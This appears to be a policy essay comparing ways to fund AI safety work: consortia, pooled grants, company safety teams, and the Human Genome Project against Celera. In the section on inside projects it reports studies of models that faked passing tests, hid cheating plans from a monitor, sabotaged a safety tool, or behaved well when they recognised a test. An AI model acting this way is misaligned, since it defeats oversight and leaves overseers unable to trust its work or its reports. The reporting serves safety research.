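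Outside teams have done more of the building, with money from the AI Safety Fund. Four of the Forum's members and several charitable donors set up this $12 million fund in 2023. It awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and $5.2 million to 11 in its second. The nonprofit SecureBio used one of these grants to build a 322-question test of whether a model can help solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Safety teams and academic researchers can now use the test.

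NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2023 and brought in more than 280 organizations. Members sign research agreements with NIST and contribute expertise, data, products or models. In May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a new emphasis on measurement, innovation and adoption, which FedScoop describes as part of a continuing move away from safety.

NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, describe six task groups:

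- One is writing "zero drafts", early versions of standards for AI testing that private standards bodies can then develop.
- One is preparing tools for NIST's program on the risks and effects of AI.
- One is looking for gaps in the science of AI evaluation.
- One is working with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on the weaknesses of language models used for intelligence analysis.
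- One is designing standard forms for documenting models and datasets.
- One compares ways to evaluate chemical and biological risks.

NIST expected this work to resume in earnest only in August 2026, more than two and a half years after the consortium began. The zero drafts look the most promising, because NIST has long experience with standards and 280 organizations can usefully comment on a draft, while writing a program together would be much harder. Members can't say much in public about the consortium beyond a paragraph that NIST has approved. This protects NIST from companies that might advertise its endorsement, but it also makes the work harder for outsiders to judge.

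**MLCommons** is best known for measuring how fast computers run AI. In December 2024 it launched AILuminate, which grades the safety of AI systems by their answers to hazardous requests. Academics from Stanford, Columbia and TU Eindhoven worked on it with engineers from companies including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). A group of AI models grades the answers, and MLCommons publishes results for the systems it tests in English and French. This is engineering work, and MLCommons spends slightly more each year than a middle-sized FRO.

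MLCommons's newer jailbreak test illustrates the problem with a consortium judging its own members. MLCommons tried a draft version on 39 systems from leading vendors. None got a security grade above "Good", and none resisted jailbreaks better than it handled ordinary hazardous requests. But MLCommons removed the systems' names from the results, so customers couldn't use them to choose a safer product. This followed its general policy for unfinished benchmarks, and ranking companies with an unreliable test would be unfair. Still, an independent group can be bolder. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI launched a public ranking of four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)).

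### The Alignment Project as a pooled fund

Companies can also pool money without running the work together. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which combines money from the British, Canadian and Australian governments, companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and charitable funders. It started with £15 million in July 2025 and had £27 million by February 2026. About a fifth came from OpenAI, which says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money gives it no influence over which projects are funded. This arrangement avoids the main weakness of a board of competitors, as long as the companies keep contributing without controlling how the money is spent.

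The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The winners include two Stanford physicists studying how to make the outcome of AI training more predictable, and a group of economists working on what an AI system should remember and forget. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

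At $350,000 per person-year, the smallest grant pays for about ten weeks of one engineer's time and the largest for almost four years. These amounts are enough for a mathematical result, an experiment on a small model, a prototype or a specialized test like SecureBio's. Some recipients also get free computing.

Such grants are too small for a project like the Great Refactor. If a team spent half of a £1 million grant on AI translation at the cost per line of the Bun rewrite, it could translate about two million lines of code. The other half would pay only two engineers for a year to check all of that code, persuade maintainers to switch to it, and fix what broke.

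The full £27 million (about $36 million) would fund almost exactly one middle-sized FRO. Splitting it among sixty small projects is better when nobody knows which ideas will work. But nobody is responsible for turning the projects' results into one finished tool, and a successful team has to find its next funder. The institute had promised a second round in summer 2026, but now says in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar program this year.

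### Whether a consortium could do heavy engineering

Consortia have done best when members needed the same thing and lost little by sharing it. That describes SEMATECH's turn to equipment, MLCommons' tests, the exchange of jailbreaks, and the SL5 Task Force's standard for secure data centers. But no AI consortium has yet done heavy engineering on the scale of the three example projects. The closest parallels are in ordinary software, where the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and its Alpha-Omega fund pay for work on widely used code, and the seL4 Foundation supports the verified kernel.

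The secure computing cluster is the best opportunity for a consortium to do more. AI companies buy much of their hardware from the same suppliers, and all of them would benefit from better one-way data links and from chips that let people use a model without reading its weights. They could pay suppliers to develop these parts, publish the specifications, and still compete on their models. If the Forum's six members each committed $10 million a year for five years, and a government matched it, the consortium would have $120 million a year. That could pay for parts that every full-scale secure data center needs, though not for building the data center itself.

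It is unclear whether AI companies would agree to form a consortium. American chipmakers united against foreign competitors, but the leading AI companies mostly compete with one another. They all fear state hackers, but each can hope that another will pay to develop the defenses. A government could test how much the companies want these defenses by offering matching funds only after they commit to several years of fixed dues.

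## The case for teams inside AI companies

A safety team inside an AI company can study a new model months before customers see it, change how the company trains it, and run experiments on the company's own chips. It doesn't have to collect dues from competitors or ask anyone for access to a model. If the team finds a better method, it can take it directly to colleagues who could use it in the next model.

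Supporters of these teams argue that alignment depends on details of training that outsiders never see. An outside nonprofit with a promising method has to persuade a company to risk using it in a very expensive training run. An employee can start with a small trial and, if it fails, find out why and try again the next week. Employees can also object to a launch while there is still time to change the model.

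AI companies can easily afford such work. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. IFP's five-year budget for the Great Refactor is about $98 million, which Anthropic takes in every 13 hours. The company could also pay the AI specialists whom a focused research organization (FRO) struggles to hire. Whether it would choose to spend the money depends mostly on what it would get in return.

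### Three projects that needed inside access

AI companies train many models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat during this training. It sometimes made a program exit before the tests could run, so that they appeared to pass. A weaker model that read the first model's written reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions.

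The researchers then penalized the model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down the plan. Outsiders couldn't have run this experiment, because OpenAI hides the full reasoning of its models from customers and only its staff could change the reward.

At Anthropic, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from Claude's training. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. For example, when they asked it to work on code for a safety research tool, it tried to weaken the tool 12% of the time. The best remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating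 was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but mostly didn't pick up the other bad behavior. Anthropic then began using the remedy in training Claude, which no outside team could have arranged so quickly.

Outsiders had already found a related effect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code through a service OpenAI sells to anyone, and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers needed inside access only to show that a company's real training tasks could cause something similar. MacDiarmid and colleagues chose tasks they knew a model could cheat on, so their result shows a risk in training but doesn't establish that the Claude models customers use are affected.

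In the third project, Anthropic researchers used interpretability to study Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. They looked inside the model for patterns of activity linked to recognizing an artificial test. When they suppressed these patterns, the model behaved badly somewhat more often in some tests, so part of its good behavior seems to have depended on recognizing that it was being tested. An academic could try the same technique on a model with public weights, but only Anthropic could apply it to this model before the release.

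All three were research projects by fairly small teams. None required the years of engineering that a secure cluster or a rewrite of hundreds of libraries would take. Companies have a longer record of such work in formal verification.

### Amazon's automated reasoning group

Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has used formal methods since 2011. Engineers there began by writing precise descriptions of their designs in a language called TLA+. A program then searched the possible sequences of events for one that would cause a failure. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes a flaw that the program found in a database service. The flaw could have lost customers' data, but only after at least 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had missed it.

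AWS later set up an automated reasoning group under Byron Cook, who had worked on verification at Microsoft. The group began proving properties of code as well as checking designs. With Galois, a company from DARPA's HACMS program, it verified important parts of s2n, Amazon's open-source software for encrypting internet connections. *Continuous Formal Verification of Amazon s2n* (Chudnov et al., 2018) explains that a computer reruns the proofs whenever an engineer changes the code. This matters because an old proof offers little protection once the program has changed.

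The group also made proofs an ordinary, visible feature of a commercial product. Every AWS customer writes access policies, which determine who may read or change its data, and mistakes in them are easy to make. Amazon's tool Zelkova translates a policy into logic and uses a solver to check whether, say, a stranger on the internet could open a private file. By 2022 the tool was running a billion solver queries a day, according to Rungta's *A Billion SMT Queries a Day*.

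The group's work on the AWS authorization engine, the software that applies these policies, most closely resembles the Great Refactor. Other AWS services call the engine a billion times a second. Over four years, Chakarov and colleagues built a replacement in Dafny, a language that lets engineers write code and proofs together, and showed that it behaved like the old engine. AWS switched over in 2024 without incident, and the new engine was three times as fast (*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, 2024).

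AWS kept paying for proofs because a flaw in its access controls could expose thousands of customers and damage its whole business. Proofs also let engineers speed up critical code they would otherwise be afraid to touch, and they helped AWS sell to cautious customers such as banks. AWS also owned the code, employed the engineers and decided when to switch, so the team didn't have to win over volunteer maintainers.

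The public gained too, though less directly. Amazon gives away s2n, and it employs Leonardo de Moura, who still leads the technical work on Lean at the FRO. But Amazon had no comparable reason to rewrite other people's small libraries.

### Microsoft's Project Everest

In 2016 researchers at Microsoft, the French institute Inria, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Edinburgh started Project Everest to verify all the software behind HTTPS, which protects most web traffic. They wanted a "drop-in replacement" that anyone could use instead of the existing software.

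The Everest team completed several excellent components. Mozilla used Everest's verified encryption code in Firefox, and the developers of Linux and Python later adopted parts of it. Microsoft used a tool called EverParse to generate verified code for reading incoming messages in Hyper-V, the software that runs virtual machines in its cloud. A badly formed message there could let one customer attack others. But the complete HTTPS replacement never became a standard part of Windows. Microsoft already had working HTTPS software, and switching would have meant years of testing and compatibility work for a benefit that customers might not notice.

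Everest arguably did more for the public than Amazon's group, because competitors could use its best parts for free. Its record also supports the lesson from Amazon. Microsoft put a verified tool into a major product when it solved a problem the product's engineers had, but work that mostly benefited the rest of the internet depended on a research division's interest and on whoever wanted to use parts of it.

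By this standard, Anthropic's remedy for cheating is a good project for a company. Customers dislike a coding assistant that fakes its test results, so a fix helps sales as well as safety. A company gains much less from safety work on a kind of model it might not build for five years.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI tried to commit itself to that longer-term work in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The team's goal was to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

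The promise was less generous than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the computing OpenAI had secured by 2023, and the company was adding chips quickly. If its total supply grew tenfold, the same amount would be 2% of the total. OpenAI also promised to provide the computing over four years but published no schedule, so it could have delivered a quarter each year or left most of it until the end.

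The team apparently got much less than it expected. Kahn (2024) reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never came close to providing 20%. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he said publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. He added that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into its four-year plan. The company said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

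Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the promise. A grant agreement would have specified the amount and date of each payment, but OpenAI had only made an announcement. The team's leaders had no other supply of chips, and once they resigned, nobody was left to insist on the original terms. An outside funder could avoid some of these problems by asking a company to state its contribution in chip-hours per quarter, then publishing how much the team had received.

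### Safety teams in 2026

OpenAI has kept reorganizing its safety work. Its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The merger could help safety researchers by bringing them closer to training, which is the main reason for having them inside the company. But it also puts their budget under a manager who has to deliver new models.

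Anthropic has had separate groups for alignment science, interpretability and testing models for dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind described a similar arrangement in 2024, with one team for the long-term safety of very capable AI and another in the same division for the safety of its Gemini models. This lets the long-term team keep its own agenda while others handle the next release.

A safety team can usually advise against a release but not stop it. The table, based on *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), compares who holds power over release decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic.

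| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | An independent trust chooses four of seven; the founders control the vote on the rest |
| Who decides that a model is safe enough to release | The chief executive or a delegate, on advice from an internal safety group | Unclear from its filing to go public |
| Who can overrule that decision | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release | No explicit rule that executives must defer to the board |

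OpenAI's committee has the clearest formal powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which gives him some distance from the business, but many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI's history is a reason for caution about such powers. Its directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but pressure from employees and investors brought him back four days later, and most of those directors left. An independent review found that they had fired him over a breakdown in trust, not over safety.

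Two resignations in the autumn of 2026 drew much more attention to these arrangements. On September 8, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that both it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives in a race to superintelligence. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Few senior employees could agree with such a criticism in public and keep their jobs. But Hubinger's answer also means that Anthropic was building more capable models without knowing how to make them safe.

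David Robinson quit OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic* on October 3, he criticized the company's culture rather than any missing rule. He thought OpenAI moved from launch to launch too quickly to be careful, and wanted AI companies to work with the rigor of a nuclear plant. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) also describes his argument that a culture of rapid development makes failures more likely. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Days later, Yoshua Bengio urged other safety-minded employees to leave the leading companies too.

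### Did the research get worse?

These episodes are better evidence about whether companies keep their promises than about the quality of their research. OpenAI very probably broke its promise about computing power, though the most specific account comes from anonymous sources. Whether it disbanded the preparedness team is still in dispute. Neither departure shows that the companies' alignment experiments are poor, since Coxon didn't work on a safety team and Robinson mainly criticized how OpenAI prepares its launches.

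The Superalignment team did good research in the short time it existed. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) studied how people might supervise an AI smarter than themselves. In its experiments, a model about as capable as GPT-2 took the place of the human supervisors and trained the much stronger GPT-4. With an improved training method, GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Other members of the team extracted 16 million features, or recognizable patterns of activity, from GPT-4, and OpenAI published the result a month after dissolving the team.

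The team might have run other valuable experiments with more chips, but there is no way to check. OpenAI clearly lost some of its best people through the dissolution. The field lost less, because Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and continued similar research there.

Selective publication is harder to rule out. Baker, MacDiarmid and their colleagues published results that don't flatter their employers, which is encouraging, but the public can't see what the companies held back. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some papers it considered strategically important. A company with such a policy could do first-rate safety research but publish it too late for others to use.

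### Ownership and safety budgets

A company's owners can affect safety research without ever discussing it, because they influence how much the company can spend on work that earns nothing. Anthropic's owners changed in November 2026, when the company went public. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion.

Those investors have very little formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. One special share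 gives the seven founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. The founders wanted extra votes partly to protect themselves from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

Anthropic's dual-class share structure should make a safety budget easier to defend. If a fund manager complained that the company was spending too much on interpretability, the founders could ignore the complaint. But shareholders who wanted more spending on safety couldn't force the founders to provide it either. That would be up to the trust, through the directors it elects. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trust's four current members as the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal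 Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and adds that the founders and employees together can overrule them.

The share price can still influence people who don't fear a shareholder vote. Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth $20 billion at the offering price. They have all pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. Many employees own stock as well. Anthropic may also need to raise more money, since Mowshowitz estimates its commitments for computing at roughly $800 billion. If it promised 20% of that to alignment, as OpenAI once did with its own computing, the promise would be worth $160 billion, so it isn't surprising that companies avoid repeating it.

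Anthropic's filing describes a strong business reason to pay for alignment. The company's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that misaligned models could undermine this work or introduce flaws into future models. Anthropic also warns that its ability to measure alignment may decline as models get better at hiding their aims. AWS paid for proofs because a flaw in its access controls would threaten its whole business, and Anthropic now has a similar reason to check the models it relies on.

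Unfortunately, the same reliance on AI also pushes the company to move faster. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also thinks the company plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety. Anthropic has sometimes acted more bravely than the filing suggests. In early 2026 it refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic lost customers as a result, but the dispute was about how people use its models, so it is weak evidence of how the company would divide its chips between a safety team and a product team in a bad quarter.

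The listing could also help fund work outside the company. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic has put about 5% of its stock into its own Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $70 billion at the offering price. If the fund spent 1% of that on safety engineering, it could pay for seven projects the size of the Great Refactor. The fund would need to sell Anthropic stock or borrow against it, so those projects would also have an interest in the company's share price.

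## Central coordination and open data: the Human Genome Project and Celera

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, or any donor with enough money for several safety engineering projects, could pay for one coordinated effort or let teams compete. Advocates of the five forms disagree about which approach works better. Consortia pool their members' work, DARPA often pays several teams to attack the same problem, and companies compete by default. The sequencing of the human genome allows an unusually direct comparison, because a public project and a private company attempted it at the same time.

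The human genome carries a person's inherited instructions in a string of about three billion chemical letters, of four kinds. Sequencing the genome means working out their order.

### How the public project worked

The Human Genome Project formally began in October 1990 under two US agencies. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) provided about two thirds of the early US funding. The rest came from the Department of Energy, which explains that its predecessors had studied how radiation damages genes since the first atomic bombs. The agencies planned to spend about $200 million a year for 15 years and finish in 2005. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, became the third large funder, and groups in France, Germany, Japan and China also took part. Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, report that NIH and the Wellcome Trust together paid for 90% of the human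 sequencing, which gave them a great deal of power over the other participants.

For the first five years the project did little human sequencing. Its scientists mapped the chromosomes, improved the technology and practiced on smaller genomes, including those of yeast and a tiny worm. John Sulston's group near Cambridge and Robert Waterston's in St. Louis worked together on the worm, and by late 1995 they had sequenced more of a single genome than any other partnership. In 1996 NIH gave six teams pilot grants to sequence about 3% of the human genome before the agency decided how to scale up. The grants lasted two years, with a third year for teams that performed well.

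The spending figures in the table come from the Department of Energy's *Budget* page and leave out the Wellcome Trust and other foreign funders.

| End of fiscal year | US spending since 1988 | Progress on the human genome |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $1.04 billion | Maps well advanced; pilot sequencing about to start |
| 1998 | $1.86 billion | About 6% of the sequence finished |
| 2001 | $2.93 billion | Draft published, covering about 94% of the genome |
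| 2003 | $3.80 billion | Finished sequence announced |

By autumn 1998, the agencies had spent almost half of the eventual total and had about 6% of the sequence. A funder who judged the project only by finished letters might have canceled it. Sequencing cost about 50 cents per finished letter in 1998, and the project aimed to get below 25 cents. By November 2002, the cost had fallen below 9 cents, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Three billion letters would cost $1.5 billion at the 1998 price and $270 million at the later one, so it made sense to do most of the sequencing late.

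Francis Collins, who led the NIH side, told CBS News that the American share finished ahead of schedule and under budget. The project's announcement of completion in April 2003 confirms the schedule claim. The budget claim depends on adjusting for inflation, since the agencies spent more than the original $3 billion in total. That total also covered other species' genomes and research on the ethics of genetics, so it is more than the cost of sequencing the human genome alone.

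The project's leaders used several rules to hold the centers accountable. They agreed that a finished sequence could contain no more than one error in 10,000 letters. Centers had to say in advance which regions they would sequence, and from 1997 they could reserve only about three times as much as they had released the year before. This limit stopped ambitious groups from claiming a chromosome and then making little progress on it. Centers also agreed to exchange raw data so that others could reassemble it and look for mistakes.

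### The Bermuda rules

Under a policy from 1992, centers could keep their data private for up to six months. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda and agreed that large centers would post any assembled stretch of human DNA longer than 1,000 letters on their websites, preferably every day. The centers would also send finished sequence to public databases immediately.

Sulston and Waterston proposed daily release because it had worked in the worm genome project. Each center could see what the others had done, so two groups were less likely to sequence the same region. Outsiders could find errors early. Daily release also stopped the large centers, which received most of the money, from studying the most interesting genes before anyone else could see them. Many at the meeting wanted to prevent patents on stretches of DNA whose function nobody knew, and publishing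 the sequence made such patents much harder to get.

Some companies wanted open data too. In 1994 the drug company Merck worried that broad patents on gene fragments would obstruct its research. It paid Waterston's team to put the sequences of such fragments in a public database within 48 hours, and the team had released about 163,000 by August 1995. An AI company might similarly pay for a public security tool if it would otherwise have to depend on a rival's.

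Two experienced geneticists objected to the Bermuda rules. Maynard Olson, who did not want to patent sequences, thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machines were working properly. Craig Venter, who ran a nonprofit sequencing institute, argued that daily release was unsuitable for many smaller laboratories. The project partly addressed these concerns by labeling early data as unfinished.

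Compliance was uneven. Maxson Jones and colleagues found that in 1997 some centers were still releasing data only every three months because of technical problems. NIH could make rapid release a condition of its grants, but American law prevented it from forbidding patents outright. Elbert Branscomb, who directed the Energy Department's sequencing center, described the main sanction as "punishment by public humiliation".

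The funders went further with Germany, whose research ministry had promised German companies early access to the data. Laboratories there could keep their results confidential for up to six months, and the companies then had three months of privileged access. In March 1997 Collins and his counterpart at the Energy Department wrote that, if this continued, Germany would not really be part of the project. The ministry exempted its human sequencing laboratories within a year. It later said it couldn't trace any patents to the companies' early access.

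Safety engineering teams could adopt similar rules, but they would need a funder willing to exclude teams that broke them. Member companies fund the Frontier Model Forum, so its staff would find it hard to write a letter like the one Collins sent.

### Celera's challenge

In May 1998, Venter and the maker of a fast new sequencing machine announced a company, later named Celera, that would sequence the human genome within three years and for much less money than the public project. They planned to sell access to a database and to patent a limited number of valuable genes.

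Celera also used a different method. Sequencing machines could read only about 500 letters at a time, so scientists had to break DNA into fragments, read each one, and join those whose ends overlapped. The public project used the clone-by-clone method. It first divided the genome into pieces of very roughly 150,000 letters, copied (cloned) each piece in bacteria, and found its place on a map of the chromosomes. A center then broke up one piece at a time and reassembled it. Celera used whole-genome shotgun sequencing, which skipped the map. The company broke up the entire genome at once and relied on computers to join tens of millions of fragments.

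The shotgun method avoided years of mapping but made assembly harder, because long stretches of the genome repeat. If the same 5,000 letters appear in a thousand places, a 500-letter fragment from the middle could come from any of them. With the clone-by-clone method, the fragment comes from one known piece of the genome, which may contain the repeat only once. The public project's leaders had considered the shotgun method and rejected it, mostly because they expected gaps and errors.

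*The Celera paper* (Weitzman, 2001) describes Celera's factory-scale operation, in which 300 machines read 175,000 fragments a day. The company finished its sequencing in nine months.

The public project had to defend its existence. Venter suggested that it leave the human genome to Celera and sequence the mouse genome instead. In June 1998 a congressional committee asked whether Celera had made the federal program redundant. Collins replied that the company had promised to release data only every three months, and that its owners could go back on even that promise. The Energy Department considered its own collaboration with Celera, but dropped the idea after the Wellcome Trust found out. Public funding continued, and in 1999 the project concentrated its sequencing in five large centers, which used the same new machines as Celera.

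The race ended in a negotiated tie. Both sides announced their drafts with President Clinton at the White House in June 2000 and published them in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing the human genome, while the public project continued for two more years to close gaps and correct errors.

### Whether competition sped up the work

The timing suggests that competition from Celera sped up the public project. Five months after Venter's announcement, the public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003 and added a plan for a draft by 2001. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, notes that many observers credit Celera with this change. The Wellcome Trust also increased its funding in response to Celera.

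However, the public project would probably have sped up anyway. Sulston and Waterston had said in 1995 that they could beat the 2005 deadline with gradual improvements to existing methods, and the new machines were for sale to everyone. American spending didn't jump either. It rose by 4% in fiscal 1999 and by 14% in 2000, about the same as the increase in 1998, before Celera could have affected the budget. Competition seems to have mattered more for how the project used its money. The project published a rough version of nearly the whole genome before perfecting each part. It also put fewer centers in charge, which addressed Venter's long-standing complaint that the public effort was too fragmented.

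Celera's speed is also weaker evidence for private research than it looks, because the company could download its competitor's results. *The sequence of the human genome* (2001) reports that Venter's team read each letter about five times on average. The team then cut the public sequence into 550-letter segments and added them to its own data. These segments were equivalent to almost three more readings wherever public sequence existed, so more than a third of the data in those regions came from the public project. Celera also benefited from years of public spending on methods and training, which a comparison of the two budgets would miss.

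The public scientists thought Celera had relied on their work even more than these figures suggest. Sulston (2002), in *The Common Thread*, recalls waiting almost three years to see whether the company could sequence the genome faster, more cheaply and more completely. In 2002 he, Waterston and Eric Lander argued that Celera had cut up the public sequence so regularly that a computer could easily reassemble it. Celera's scientists rejected the criticism two weeks later, according to Maher, in *Public-Private Genome Debate Resurfaces*. In 2004 they published a new assessment of the company's work, which Venter said he hoped would end the "whining" that nobody could assemble the genome without public data. Holding (2004), in *Celera defends human sequence*, reports that a critic from the public project was unimpressed.

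Venter was probably right that the shotgun method could produce a useful human genome by itself. Celera had already used it on the fruit fly. But the human genome Celera published in 2001 used public data, so nobody knows how good a purely private version would have been at the time, or how long it would have taken.

### What Celera's restrictions cost

From 2001 to 2003, Celera relied mainly on contracts to control access to genes that it had sequenced and the public project had not. Academics could use the data free for noncommercial research but couldn't pass it on. Drug companies reportedly paid $5–15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a license. Customers paid even though they knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003.

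Williams used this temporary control to measure how restrictions affect later research. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 had been under Celera's terms. For each gene, she counted publications linking it to a disease or other trait, and recorded whether scientists had established such a link and whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on it.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
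|---|---|---|
| Average number of publications since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Share with at least a tentative link to a trait | 40% | 56% |
| Share used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

This comparison exaggerates the effect of the restrictions. The public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, so the genes left for Celera were less promising on average. When Williams controlled for how much scientists had published about each gene before 2001, the gap in publications shrank by more than half but didn't disappear.

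She therefore also followed the same genes over time. Research on a gene increased once it entered the public domain, and stayed higher. Finally, she compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene didn't predict its release year. The genes released in 2003 eventually attracted about as many new publications as those released in 2002, but knowledge about them remained behind for years. The one-year delay seems to have set research on them back by about a year, and researchers never made up the difference.

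Overall, Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20–30%. She gives two possible reasons. The first, from economic theory, is that a company that wanted a license had to reveal its idea to Celera, which might then develop a competing product. The second, from her informal conversations with academics, is that they were unsure what the contract allowed. One scientist didn't know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

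Scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes instead, in which case the total loss was smaller. Williams also doesn't judge whether Celera's entry was good overall. The restrictions covered only 6% of genes, so if those genes were as important as the rest, a 20–30% reduction is 1–2% of all such research. If competition brought the whole genome forward by even a few months, the benefit could easily have been larger than that loss. But the restrictions covered few genes and ended soon because the public project kept going. If Congress had canceled it in 1998, Celera could have imposed its terms on far more of the genome for much longer.

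Later research on patents suggests otherwise. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications. They found that patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so a simple comparison would be misleading. After accounting for this in two ways, they concluded that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later innovation.

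The two results are compatible. A patent is a public document, so other scientists can read the sequence and start work, whereas Celera's customers had to accept a contract before they could see the data. If that explains the difference, an institution that builds safety tools should worry less about who owns them than about whether people can get and share them without negotiating. For example, a company could keep the copyright in a C-to-Rust translation tool and do little harm if it gave everyone a simple, permanent license.

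### Measurable targets in safety engineering

The Human Genome Project could coordinate groups in six countries partly because they agreed on what to count. NIH could ask how many finished letters of DNA a center had produced, what each had cost, and how many errors another center had found, so it didn't have to rely on reputation when choosing which centers to expand. Celera and the public project could also race each other because they had roughly the same goal.

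Even in sequencing, a simple count of output could mislead. Advisers reviewing the department's sequencing center for the Department of Energy proposed that it raise output from 40 million letters of DNA in 1999 to 200 million in 2003, while cutting the cost per letter from 50 cents to 20. But they insisted that the center first show it could produce high-quality sequence, even if this made it slower and more expensive for two years. The definition of a finished genome was also partly a convention. The project declared success in 2003 with some regions still missing because no existing technology could read them, and scientists didn't publish a complete human genome until 2022.

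The three example projects differ in how closely they resemble sequencing.

| Project | When it is finished | Useful unit cost | How to check the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome | At most one error in 10,000 letters, with few gaps | Dollars per finished letter | Another center reassembles the data |
| Rewriting libraries | Users have switched to versions that behave like the old ones | Dollars per line, although some lines are much harder than others | Tests, fuzzing and sometimes proofs |
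| Secure cluster | The facility meets the SL5 standard | None, because there may be only one | Inspections and red teams with far less money than a state |
| Alignment testing | Nobody has agreed on an end point | Dollars per experiment, which says little about safety | Tests that the model may recognize |

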